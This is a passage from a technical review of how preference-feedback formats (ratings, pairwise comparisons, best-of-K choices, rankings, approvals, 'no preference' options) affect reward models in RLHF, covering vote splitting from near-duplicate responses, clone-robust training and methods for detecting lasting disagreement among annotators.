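Bansal and colleagues found that the two formats disagree on nearly 60% of pairs. Most of those disagreements involve a tie, which is unsurprising when many responses get a 5 or a 6. Reversals are less common, but when humans gave the feedback and both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in a third of cases.

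Some of the disagreement probably arose because different people gave the ratings and the choices. Bansal and colleagues checked how well one person's choices matched the pooled choices of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between the human ratings and choices in the table when scored the same way. Changing the format therefore seems to have lowered agreement about as much as changing the person. However, pooled answers should be more consistent than one person's, so format may still have some effect.

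In one test, when annotators rated two responses side by side, 58% of pairs came out in a different order than they did under separate ratings. The scale was the same, so seeing the other response may itself change the rating, although random variation would also cause some of these differences.

### The evaluation can favour the training format

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model selected the best of 64 responses written by Alpaca. Annotators then compared the selected responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

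When the annotators chose between two responses, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on choices, so training on choices looked about twice as useful. When the annotators rated each response separately, training on ratings added 5 points and training on choices added 4.3, which is no real difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a similar pattern as a judge. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs before training, so the difference in loss functions doesn't explain it.

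A developer who evaluates only with comparisons could overestimate how much training on comparisons helps. All of Tang and Feng's benchmarks use comparisons. Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, which is closer to the conditions of a rating.

### Six kinds of feedback in control tasks

Metz and colleagues compared a wider range of feedback on ten simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or merging a car into traffic. They computed every answer from the task's true reward, so they could check how much of it each reward model recovered. Each reward model learned from 10,000 answers of one kind:

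- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two short clips of behaviour
- demonstrations by an expert agent
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such clusters.

In experiments by Metz and colleagues, the two kinds of feedback about clusters generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Comparisons had no special advantage. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

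These results don't translate easily into advice about human annotators. A person would find it hard to state the average reward of a cluster of robot positions, so 10,000 descriptions would take far more work than 10,000 comparisons. The simulation also applied noise on a comparable scale to every kind of feedback, so it can't test the usual argument for comparisons, which is that people give them more consistently than ratings.

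The experiment shows that an accurate reward model does not guarantee a good agent. For a humanoid robot, some agents performed nearly as well as an expert although their reward models correlated poorly with the true reward. For a four-legged robot, the agents were mediocre even though the correlation was high. Comparing formats by the accuracy of their reward models could therefore be misleading, although it takes less compute than training a policy on each one.

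Metz and colleagues combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of the six reward models. On one running task, the average matched the best single kind, but on a walking task it did no better than a typical one. Averaging separately trained models may lose the theoretical benefit of combining formats, because a bad model makes the average less accurate even where a good one is right.

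### Misjudging how reliable annotators are

To combine formats properly, a developer needs to know how reliable each one is. The choice formula represents reliability as the sharpness $s$, which developers often set to 1 for every format. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when this value is wrong. They simulated people who made mistakes at different rates and gave only five answers about how an agent should move around a grid.

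Overestimating annotators' reliability did much more harm than underestimating it. The shirt example shows why. Suppose a developer thinks A is equally likely to score 3 points above D or 3 points below it, and an annotator picks D by mistake. If the developer assumes $s = 1$, this answer makes it seem 20 times as likely that D scores higher than that A does. At $s = 3$ it seems about 8,100 times as likely, and at $s = 0.3$ only 2.5 times. With few answers, there may not be enough others to correct the mistake.

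Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who are unsure of $s$ to guess low, because a low guess does little harm if the annotator is reliable. They prove that if the annotator never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their answers whatever value of $s$ the developer assumes. If the annotator does make a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed $s$ rises.

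Adjusting the penalty $\beta$ can largely make up for a wrong $s$ when all the training data is in one format, but not when the data mixes formats. If the same $s$ is used for careful comparisons and hasty thumbs-ups, the thumbs-ups get too much weight whatever $\beta$ is.

The best format to ask for also depends on how reliable people are. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from people who rarely made mistakes, but comparisons were more informative from people who often did. A careless demonstrator can do almost anything, and most of it reveals little about the reward. With a comparison, the developer picks the two options, so even a careless person is answering a useful question.

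Ghosal and colleagues estimated $s$ by asking people to pursue a goal that the researchers already knew. In a study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. Estimating $s$ improved the reward functions learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. The method is harder to apply to chatbots, since few people can reliably judge answers according to somebody else's taste. In simulations, it also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

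### What each format costs annotators

Few studies measure how much time and effort each format takes from real people. There seems to be no published experiment that collected pairwise comparisons, top-k lists and approvals from people for the same chatbot responses and then trained a model on each.

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of annotators' time. It was written in 2022 but not posted until October 2026. Each of 360 online participants used one of six interfaces to steer a system towards better news summaries or better photo colours. People spent longer on a list than on a pair, but about the same time per item. Single ratings took longer per item than pairs.

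If this holds for chatbot responses, ranking four of them takes about twice as long as judging two, so a full ranking that gives more information per response also gives more per minute. But time per item doesn't measure accuracy, and keeping four long answers in mind is harder than comparing four photos. Ou and colleagues recommend lists in which people can also leave gaps between items to show how far apart they are.

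When responses are long, annotators seem to spend most of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, when they also marked passages in both answers. By adding a training pair for each passage that the annotator disliked, the researchers could build about ten pairs from each item instead of one. Asking for a second place or a few approvals probably also adds little time once someone has read several responses carefully.

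*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two tools for teaching a simulated robot to hop. Ten experts used each tool for 21 minutes. One tool showed pairs of video clips. The other let the experts compare groups of similar clips, and it produced 86.7% more preferences. The group tool led to the better robot in seven of the ten cases, but the experts found the pairwise tool easier to use.

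One judgement in a group comparison produces many preferences. Kompatscher and colleagues first turned each comparison into every possible pair between the two groups, and the robots often got stuck on poor behaviour. Using fewer pairs worked better. DPO similarly did poorly when it used all implied pairs. In simulations where software selected the clips and both methods had the same number of preferences, groups did worse than pairs. Much of the advantage of groups therefore came from producing more preferences, although simulated users who chose their own groups still did at least as well as with pairs.

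Collecting more answers helps only if people would give the same answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their choices between two chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better", which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but they fit Tang and Feng's suggestion about longer lists. A full ranking forces people to order responses that they can barely tell apart. A top-2 list avoids some of those decisions, and a "no preference" option would avoid more.

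There is even less evidence on fatigue. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) proposes a format that lets annotators record hesitation. Annotators using it took 38 seconds per example, compared with 45 for a simple choice and 53 for a five-point scale, and the quality of their work declined less over long sessions. The speed result is surprising because the new format asks a more complicated question. Each format had only five annotators, so one or two fast readers could have produced the difference in speed.

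## Can showing more options make the system learn the wrong preference?

Yes, it can, if some of the options are near-copies of each other and people disagree about which kind of answer they want. This happens because the Plackett-Luce model assumes that a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two, which is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls this property Luce's choice axiom and says it defines the model.

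*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the words "dog", "cat" and "feline" to illustrate the problem. Suppose people are asked which animal makes the best pet, and they split evenly between "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added, cat lovers divide their votes between two words for the same animal. The shares become 50% for "dog", 25% for "cat" and 25% for "feline", so the ratio of "dog" to "cat" goes from 1:1 to 2:1. IIA doesn't allow that ratio to change. Since "cat" and "feline" are also level, IIA predicts a third for each word, even though adding a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to change their votes.

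### How a 60% majority loses

In the central case in Xu and colleagues' paper, this makes training fail. In terms of the shirt example, suppose 60% of people want a thorough answer like A and 40% want a terse one like B. If everyone chooses between A and B, A gets 60% of the votes, and its fitted reward is higher than B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

Adding A′, a reworded copy of A, splits the people who want a thorough answer, so the votes become 30% for A, 30% for A′ and 40% for B. Plackett-Luce can match these shares exactly by giving each response a weight proportional to its votes, which puts B ahead of each version of A by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.29. But 60% of people still prefer either version of A to B, so collecting more votes only adds certainty to the wrong ranking.

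The same thing can happen when a developer samples the options from a model. Let $p$ be the share of the model's responses that are of the majority's kind, and $q$ the share of people who prefer that kind. If $m$ of the $K$ options are of the majority's kind, a reward model that scores all responses equally predicts that this kind will get $m/K$ of the votes. It actually gets $q$, provided both kinds are on the screen. The fitted reward therefore favours the majority only if $q$ is larger than the average of $m/K$ over all the mixed choice sets:

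$$q > \frac{p - p^K}{1 - p^K - (1-p)^K}$$

The denominator is the chance that a choice set contains both kinds. With four options and a model that produces the majority's kind 80% of the time, the right side is 0.3904/0.5888, or 0.66, so a 60% majority loses. The threshold rises with the number of options:

| Options shown | Support the majority's kind needs to win |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
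| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

With pairs, a kind of response needs 50% support for the fit to rank it higher, however often the model produces it, because a mixed pair always has one response of each kind. With more options, the fit favours the kind the model produces less often. For example, with four options, a kind that makes up 20% of the model's responses needs only 34% support to rank higher.

Training the policy can turn a small error in the scores into a large change in the model's answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer thorough answers and the model gives them 80% of the time. When people choose from four options, the fitted reward scores the kind of answer the minority prefers about 0.30 higher. If the developer then trains the model on that reward with $\beta = 0.1$, its share of thorough answers falls from 80% to 17%. Training on pairs from the same people would have raised it to more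 than 99%.

Near-copies are common in this kind of data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, which reappear with different wording, order or length. The number of versions an annotator sees of each answer depends on how the developer sampled the responses and has little to do with what people like. This problem could have affected the best-of-four choices in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but not Tang and Feng's experiments, in which a single reward model did all the ranking and there was no divided population whose votes could split.

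### Does it happen outside the arithmetic?

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction with one prompt and 800 queries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, and simulated annotators favoured GPT-4's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on choices between two answers reached a test accuracy of about 70%, roughly what it would get by always choosing GPT-4's answer. When the training choices had four options, accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

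This confirms that the failure carries over to a trained reward model, but no people took part and the answers came from only two sources. The result also depends heavily on the mix of options. When three of the four answers are GPT-4's, they need 75% support to come out ahead, so 70% isn't enough. With two answers from each model, any support above 50% would be enough.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran a test with more recent models in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Eight inexpensive models, some of them closely related (such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B), answered 200 prompts. Four AI judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, then picked the best of three answers. Two answers stayed the same, one from a first model and one from an outsider. The third came from either the first model's relative or an unrelated model of similar strength. Under IIA, the odds between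 the first two answers should be the same in both cases. Instead, the relative took votes mostly from the first model, which raised the outsider's log-odds against that model by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16).

That is far smaller than in the shirt example, where A′ takes all its votes from A and shifts the log-odds by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A shift of 0.10 would overturn a 52% majority but not a 60% one. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, as a reward model has to do, the effect shrank to 0.03, with an interval that includes zero. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect relatives doing well and badly on the same prompts. Two of the four judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12 in the within-prompt comparison.

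The evidence from people is more limited. Bakshi and colleagues also analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen. They found clear vote splitting for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where the shift was 0.40 (interval 0.08 to 0.69).

Xu and colleagues' example is best read as a worst case, in which copies compete only with each other. But answers from two versions of Llama differ more than two samples from one model usually do, and a developer who shows nine samples may include several copies of one answer. So the real effect in a best-of-K dataset could be well above 0.10. Nobody seems to have measured it with human annotators and a current model.

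### What approvals and second choices change

Suppose the same people mark each response acceptable or not, and approve everything of the kind they like. Then 60% approve both A and A′, and 40% approve B. The copy does no harm, because approving A′ doesn't stop anyone from approving A.

This relies on people approving both versions. If everyone who wants a thorough answer approves only their favourite, the counts go back to 30, 30 and 40. The majority's answers stay ahead as long as more than a third of these people approve both. That seems likely, and the ratings in PRISM support it. People who gave one answer an unusually high rating tended to do the same for an answer from another version of the same model, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for answers from unrelated models. But people may become pickier when they see similar answers side by side, and A might look unacceptable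 next to a slightly better A′. A thumbs-up button under a single answer avoids this because there are no other answers to compare it with.

Approvals also bring back the problem of unequal thresholds. If people who want thorough answers are strict, and on average only three in five of them approve a given thorough answer, A and A′ get 36% each and B wins with 40%. B would also win without the copy.

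AI annotators' answers can also depend on the list of options. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They gave it the correct label for a text and the strongest wrong label, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. The correct label's average probability fell only from 66% to 64%, while under IIA it would have fallen to about 49%. As with the cat lovers, the paraphrase drew its share mostly from the option it resembled. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option made the scores almost independent of the list. But the option with the highest probability of a "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the model's choice from the list. Comparing the options directly seems to have helped the model tell close ones apart.

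Asking for a second choice can also protect the majority. Someone who wants a thorough answer will put A and A′ in the top two places, so the ranking shows that they like both. The table gives the fitted lead of A over B for the same 60/40 population, negative where B is ahead.

| What people report | How the developer fits it | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between A and B | Bradley-Terry | 0.41 |
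| Best of A, A′ and B | Plackett-Luce | −0.29 |
| Best of A, A′ and B | Split into pairs | −0.29 |
| Ranking of A, A′ and B | Plackett-Luce | 0.69 |
| Ranking of A, A′ and B | Split into pairs | 0.41 |
| Approval of each response | Yes-or-no classifier | 0.81 |

Xu and colleagues suggest converting larger choices into pairs, but this works only if people have ranked the responses. In a best-of-3 choice, every vote for B gives a pair in which B beats A. A vote for A′ gives no pair between A and B, although that voter prefers A to B. A therefore wins 30 of these pairs for every 40 it loses. The earlier result that such pairs give correct scores assumed that people's choices follow Plackett-Luce, and here they don't.

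A full ranking records the missing preference, so InstructGPT's method of splitting rankings into pairs recovers the 60/40 split exactly. Top-2 lists prevent the error only when A has few versions. With three versions of A and one of B, a Plackett-Luce fit to top-2 lists still puts A slightly ahead, but with four versions of A, B leads again.

### Balancing the choice set

A developer who can tell the kinds of answer apart can show equal numbers of each. With two thorough answers and two terse ones, the votes split 30, 30, 20 and 20, and the fitted reward gives the thorough answers the correct lead of 0.41. Removing near-copies until one answer of each kind remains has the same effect.

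It is hard to know which differences matter to people. Software that groups answers by content might put A and B together, since both recommend a sensible way to treat the stain, and miss the difference in length that annotators disagree about. Balancing the options on one feature can also unbalance them on another. Showing options in pairs avoids vote splitting without any grouping, which is a good reason to prefer pairs when the options come from a single model and people are likely to disagree.

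### Reward learning that is robust to copies

Pairwise comparisons can still teach a system the wrong preference when a new option is added. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard RLHF on preferences between two options produced a policy that almost always chose the majority's favourite. After a third option was added to the data, the policy switched almost entirely to the other original option, while a voting method called a maximal lottery kept choosing the majority's favourite.

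The switch happens because of how Bradley-Terry combines conflicting preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that when every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each response ranks responses by the share of their comparisons they win. Beating a weak rival by a wide margin can raise a response's share, and adding copies of that rival gives those wins more weight.

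Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one focused on romance, one on art and one on food. 35% rank romance first, then art, then food; 25% rank romance, food, art; and 40% rank art, food, romance. Romance beats each of the others 60% of the time. Art beats food 75% of the time but beats romance only 40% of the time, so it wins 57.5% of its comparisons overall and scores lower than romance. Adding a second, nearly identical description about food leaves romance at 60% but raises art to 63%. Art now gets the higher score, even though most people prefer romance to art.

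Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, set out to prevent this. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response that is close enough to an existing one barely changes any existing score, and gives the two near-copies almost the same score. They prove that the standard method fails this test. Their alternative gives each response $y$ a weight $w(y)$ for how distinctive it is, and multiplies the loss on each comparison by both responses' weights:

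$$-\,w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The method converts the text of each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it as a point in space. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, in a unit square, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and that response and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42. In the Paris example, the two food descriptions would split food's original weight, and romance would stay ahead.

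Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if people's preferences change smoothly with distance in the embedding and the data gives accurate win rates for every pair. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the average rewards when the weights were used.

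The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and they note that ordinary answers to the same prompt might be less sharply divided by topic. Real responses also tend to appear in only one comparison each, while the proof assumes far more. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee also depends on the choice of embedding, the measure of distance and the space of possible responses. For example, "Put the shirt in the dryer" and "Don't put the shirt in the dryer" may lie close together in an embedding, even if the dryer would ruin the shirt. The method would treat these opposite instructions as near-copies and reduce the weight of both.

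The weights don't correct vote splitting. In pairs taken from best-of-3 choices, A beats B 30 times for every 40 times it loses, and multiplying both numbers by the same weight leaves the ratio unchanged. Procaccia and colleagues' method corrects how much each comparison counts, so it works only if the comparisons are right to begin with.

### Choice models without IIA

Another approach is to keep the best-of-K votes and change the formula that links them to scores. The new formula has to represent that some responses appeal to the same people. Dropping IIA isn't enough by itself. Tang and Feng's Mallows-RMJ model doesn't assume IIA, but if the votes are 30, 30 and 40, its best-fitting order still puts B first.

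The nested logit, a standard model in economics, does this by sorting options into groups. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how different the options within a group are. At $\lambda = 1$ the model is the same as Plackett-Luce, and near 0 it counts a group of equally good copies as one option. If A and A′ form a group, the 30/30/40 votes give each of them an estimated lead over B of $\ln 1.5 - \lambda \ln 2$. The lead falls from the correct 0.41 when $\lambda$ is near 0 to −0.29 when $\lambda$ is 1, and A stays ahead as long as $\lambda$ is below about 0.58.

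The same model predicts that when two options belong to the same group, the better one should win more often than their scores imply, because they share most of their features and the choice depends on the few that differ. Bakshi and colleagues checked this against 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Across pairs of versions of the same language model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes were between unrelated models.

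Nested logit needs someone to define the groups. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a model that learns from the choices themselves which options go together. It treats the options' utilities as draws from a joint normal distribution, so a person who values one option more than average may also tend to value another more. They prove that no amount of pairwise data can determine these correlations, but best-of-three choices can.

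The three words for pets show why. If every pair splits evenly, the pairwise data look the same whether "cat" and "feline" appeal to the same people or to different ones. Only the three-way vote of 50, 25 and 25 shows that "cat" and "feline" share supporters. Pairwise comparisons prevent vote splitting, but they also hide the overlap in support that causes it. A new formula wouldn't be enough to use this overlap in a chatbot. Most responses are new and have no voting history, so the reward model would have to predict from the text alone which ones appeal to the same people.

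## Can the feedback show why people disagree?

Suppose 100 annotators compare A, the thorough answer about the shirt, with B, the terse one, and 50 choose each. All of them might be unsure, leaning towards A one day and B the next. Half might firmly want thorough answers and the other half terse ones. Or none of them might care, and they chose only because the interface required it.

When annotators split evenly between A and B, the Bradley-Terry model gives both answers equal scores whatever the reason for the split, but a developer should treat each reason differently. If the annotators are unsure, the split is noise. If they form two groups with opposite preferences, no single answer will suit everyone. If they have no preference, either answer will do.

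Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of feedback can tell these cases apart. Count a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and "no preference" as 0. Three numbers then describe how a population responds to the comparison:

- The average direction, $\mu$, is the mean answer across everyone.
- Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, measures how much people differ from one another. It is the variance, across people, of the average answer each would give over many repetitions.
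- The undecided share, $\alpha$, is how often people would answer "no preference" if they could.

Suppose people with no preference pick at random when they have to choose. A's share of the votes is then $(1 + \mu)/2$, which doesn't depend on $\tau$ or $\alpha$. Anonymous forced choices therefore reveal the average direction and nothing else, however many a developer collects. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the same votes fit any values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$, from zero upwards, that stay within two limits:

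$$\alpha + |\mu| \le 1, \qquad \alpha + \tau + \mu^2 \le 1$$

If A gets 60% of the votes, $\mu$ is 0.2 and the undecided share could be anything from zero to 80%. At 80%, the remaining 20% of people all prefer A, and B's votes come entirely from undecided people, so a 60/40 split can occur even when nobody prefers B. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) similarly concludes that pairwise data encode only the overall probability that people prefer one response to the other on a given prompt.

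### Asking the same person twice

Two changes to the interface supply the missing information. A developer can ask some annotators the same question again, and can add a "no preference" button. For the even split between A and B, the results would be:

| Cause of the split | Same forced choice the second time | "No preference" clicks, if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 100% | 0% |
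| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

Telling all three groups apart requires both repeating the question and offering the button. Repetition alone can't separate unsure people from those with no preference, and the button alone can't separate unsure people from the two firmly divided camps. The first row assumes that unsure people lean one way or the other each time they answer. Anyone who would call that "no preference" belongs in the third row.

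Real populations are mixtures of these cases, so the amount of lasting disagreement matters too. If $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$ are one person's two forced choices, then lasting disagreement is their covariance:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y^{(1)} Y^{(2)}\big] - \mu^2$$

The product is +1 when the two answers match and −1 when they don't. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A in each round, and 80% give the same answer both times. The average product is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and $\mu$ is 0.2, so $\tau$ is 0.6 − 0.04, or 0.56. If everyone had picked A with a 60% chance each time, 52% would have repeated their answer, and $\tau$ would be zero. If everyone had repeated their answer, $\tau$ would be 0.96, the maximum for a 60/40 split.

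Lasting disagreement also equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer. In this example, two random annotators disagree 48% of the time and one annotator changes their answer 20% of the time, which again gives 2 × (0.48 − 0.20) = 0.56.

This second version needs far fewer answers per comparison. Estimating $\tau$ for one comparison takes many answers to that comparison, and most preference datasets have only one or a few. But a developer can average the gap over a whole dataset with three answers per comparison, two from one person and one from somebody else. The average won't show which prompts divide people, but it will show how much of the disagreement in the dataset is lasting.

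The rates at which people agree with each other and with themselves have to come from the same comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, and people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves 68% of the time, but the two groups were judging different things. Combining these rates would give a negative variance, which is impossible.

The formula also assumes the second answer is a fresh judgement. If half the people in an unsure population remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent, 75% of answers will match, and $\tau$ will appear to be 0.5 when it is really zero. Waiting a few days before asking again should help, though people's real views might change in the meantime.

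Another approach is to look for inconsistency in existing data by comparing one person's answers to similar prompts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) did this for PRISM, the dataset of ratings from the previous section. The typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of their pairs of similar prompts. This probably overstates the inconsistency, because software judged which prompts were similar, and two similar prompts can deserve different scores.

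Even a perfect estimate of $\tau$ doesn't show why people differ. The annotator who wrongly believes that hydrogen peroxide ruins white cotton will reject A every time, and so will someone who just likes short answers. Saravanan and colleagues say that lasting disagreement may reflect different values or different readings of the instructions. Asking people for their reasons would help to distinguish these causes.

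### What a "no preference" button adds

The share of people who click "no preference" is a direct estimate of $\alpha$. Annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* marked two responses as about the same in 148 of 821 judgements, or 18%. The researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, so the share may be higher for ordinary pairs.

Forced choices can make people look more opposed than they are. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs of responses and could mark the two as equally good. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. If the group that saw no difference had been forced to choose and had picked at random, about half of those pairs would have become opposite verdicts, raising the total to at least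 17%.

So far, we have assumed that undecided people pick at random, which is the most favourable assumption for forced choices. But they may favour the response on the left, or the longer one. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and the rest are evenly divided. If 75% of the undecided people click the longer response when they have to choose, it gets 60% of the votes, and a reward model will learn to favour it even though people don't prefer it overall. Showing the responses in random order removes the bias towards the left but not the one towards length. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when the size of such a bias is unknown, forced choices can't reveal even which response people prefer on average.

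One button may not be enough, because people can be undecided for different reasons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes a person who finds a choice too trivial to matter from one who finds it important but is torn. If both are forced to choose, their answers look the same as confident ones, though arguably they should carry different moral weight. For the shirt, "equally good" is probably the right label. If the question is whether to put a parent in a care home, an annotator might find one answer kinder and the other more honest, and be unable to rank them. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would record the difference.

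A developer can also show the "no preference" button both times a question is asked. This single design identifies $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$, and shows whether the same people are undecided each time. If half of the answers are "no preference", half of the people might never care, or everyone might be undecided half the time. If half of the people never care, the developer could rely on those who do.

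Annotators in a hurry can use the button to avoid thinking. Saravanan and colleagues don't test this, because all their experiments use simulated answers that follow their assumptions exactly. The experiments confirm the mathematics and show how quickly the estimates improve with more data, but they don't show how real annotators behave.

### Finding hidden groups

Once a developer knows that disagreement is lasting, the next step is to find out who wants what. Saravanan and colleagues' method measures disagreement one comparison at a time, so it doesn't show whether the people who want thorough answers about laundry also want them about tax.

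*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) studies this problem with a simple model of taste. Each response has measurable features, such as length or formality, and a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of them. People differ only in their weights, and the developer wants to know how these are distributed across the population.

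If each person makes one pairwise choice, the distribution isn't identifiable, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the population likes length and the other half dislikes it equally strongly. If the first group prefers a longer response by a gap of $d$, the overall chance that a random person picks it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This holds for every pair of responses, so the data look exactly as they would if everyone clicked at random.

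Three options break the symmetry. Take a thorough answer, a terse one and one of medium length, and compare two populations:

| | Two opposed groups | Everyone picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Each pairwise choice | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Thorough is best of three | 44% | 33% |
| Medium is best of three | 12% | 33% |
| Terse is best of three | 44% | 33% |

The first column assumes that people who like length score the thorough, medium and terse answers 2, 0 and −2, and that the others score them −2, 0 and 2. The medium answer is then chosen about half the time against either extreme, but it is rarely anyone's favourite. Only a question with at least three options can show this pattern. Rankings can also show the disagreement. If everyone has a strict order, half the opposed population ranks the answers thorough, medium, terse and the other half ranks them in reverse, whereas random clicking produces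 all six orders equally often.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from economics to show that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights, even with one choice per person. The theorem assumes the weighted-sum model and has three other main conditions. First, extreme weights must be rare enough, as they are in most standard distributions. Second, the features must vary freely over a range that includes zero. Third, the responses a person sees must be unrelated to that person's tastes. This last condition is reasonable for recruited annotators who get prompts at random, but not for users of a chat product, who ask their own questions.

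The same symmetry helps to explain why, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found, pairwise data can't reveal which responses appeal to the same people.

### Are pairwise choices really hopeless?

Pairwise rates can reveal the groups behind a disagreement if the population has a simple enough structure. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise rates almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes when there are exactly two groups, each group follows Bradley-Terry, and there are at least five responses.

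Comparing the number of pairwise rates with the number of unknowns helps explain why two groups need at least five responses. Four responses give six rates but seven unknowns, which are three score gaps for each group and the share of people in the first group. Five responses give ten rates and nine unknowns. By the same count, three groups would need at least seven responses.

"Almost always" excludes a vanishingly small set of special cases, including the perfectly balanced, perfectly opposed groups in Chidambaram and colleagues' example. Real groups are never so exactly balanced, but groups close to a special case are nearly as hard to tell apart from a single group. Suppose the groups above are 52% and 48% of the population. The thorough answer then beats the medium one 51.5% of the time and the terse one 51.9% of the time. A single group with a very slight preference for length could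 produce the same 51.5%, but it would choose thorough over terse 53.0% of the time. Telling 51.9% from 53.0% takes thousands of judgments of the same pair. If people instead chose the best of all three answers, the two opposed groups would pick the medium one 12% of the time and the single group would pick it about 33% of the time, a difference that would be obvious after a few dozen choices.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that even full rankings can fail to identify hidden groups when the number of responses is less than twice the number of groups. Two groups therefore need at least four responses, and Zhang and colleagues show that four are almost always enough, whether people rank all four or choose the best of three at a time. So a developer shouldn't expect to find hidden groups by showing everyone the same three responses. The three on each screen need to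 come from a larger, varied pool.

Another way to find groups is to record who gave each answer. Several earlier methods that Zhang and colleagues review depend on multiple comparisons from the same kind of person. Chidambaram and colleagues' training method, EM-DPO, also benefits from this. It trains one policy per group by alternating between two steps. It first estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, based on how well that group's policy predicts their choices. It then retrains every policy with DPO, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to that policy's group.

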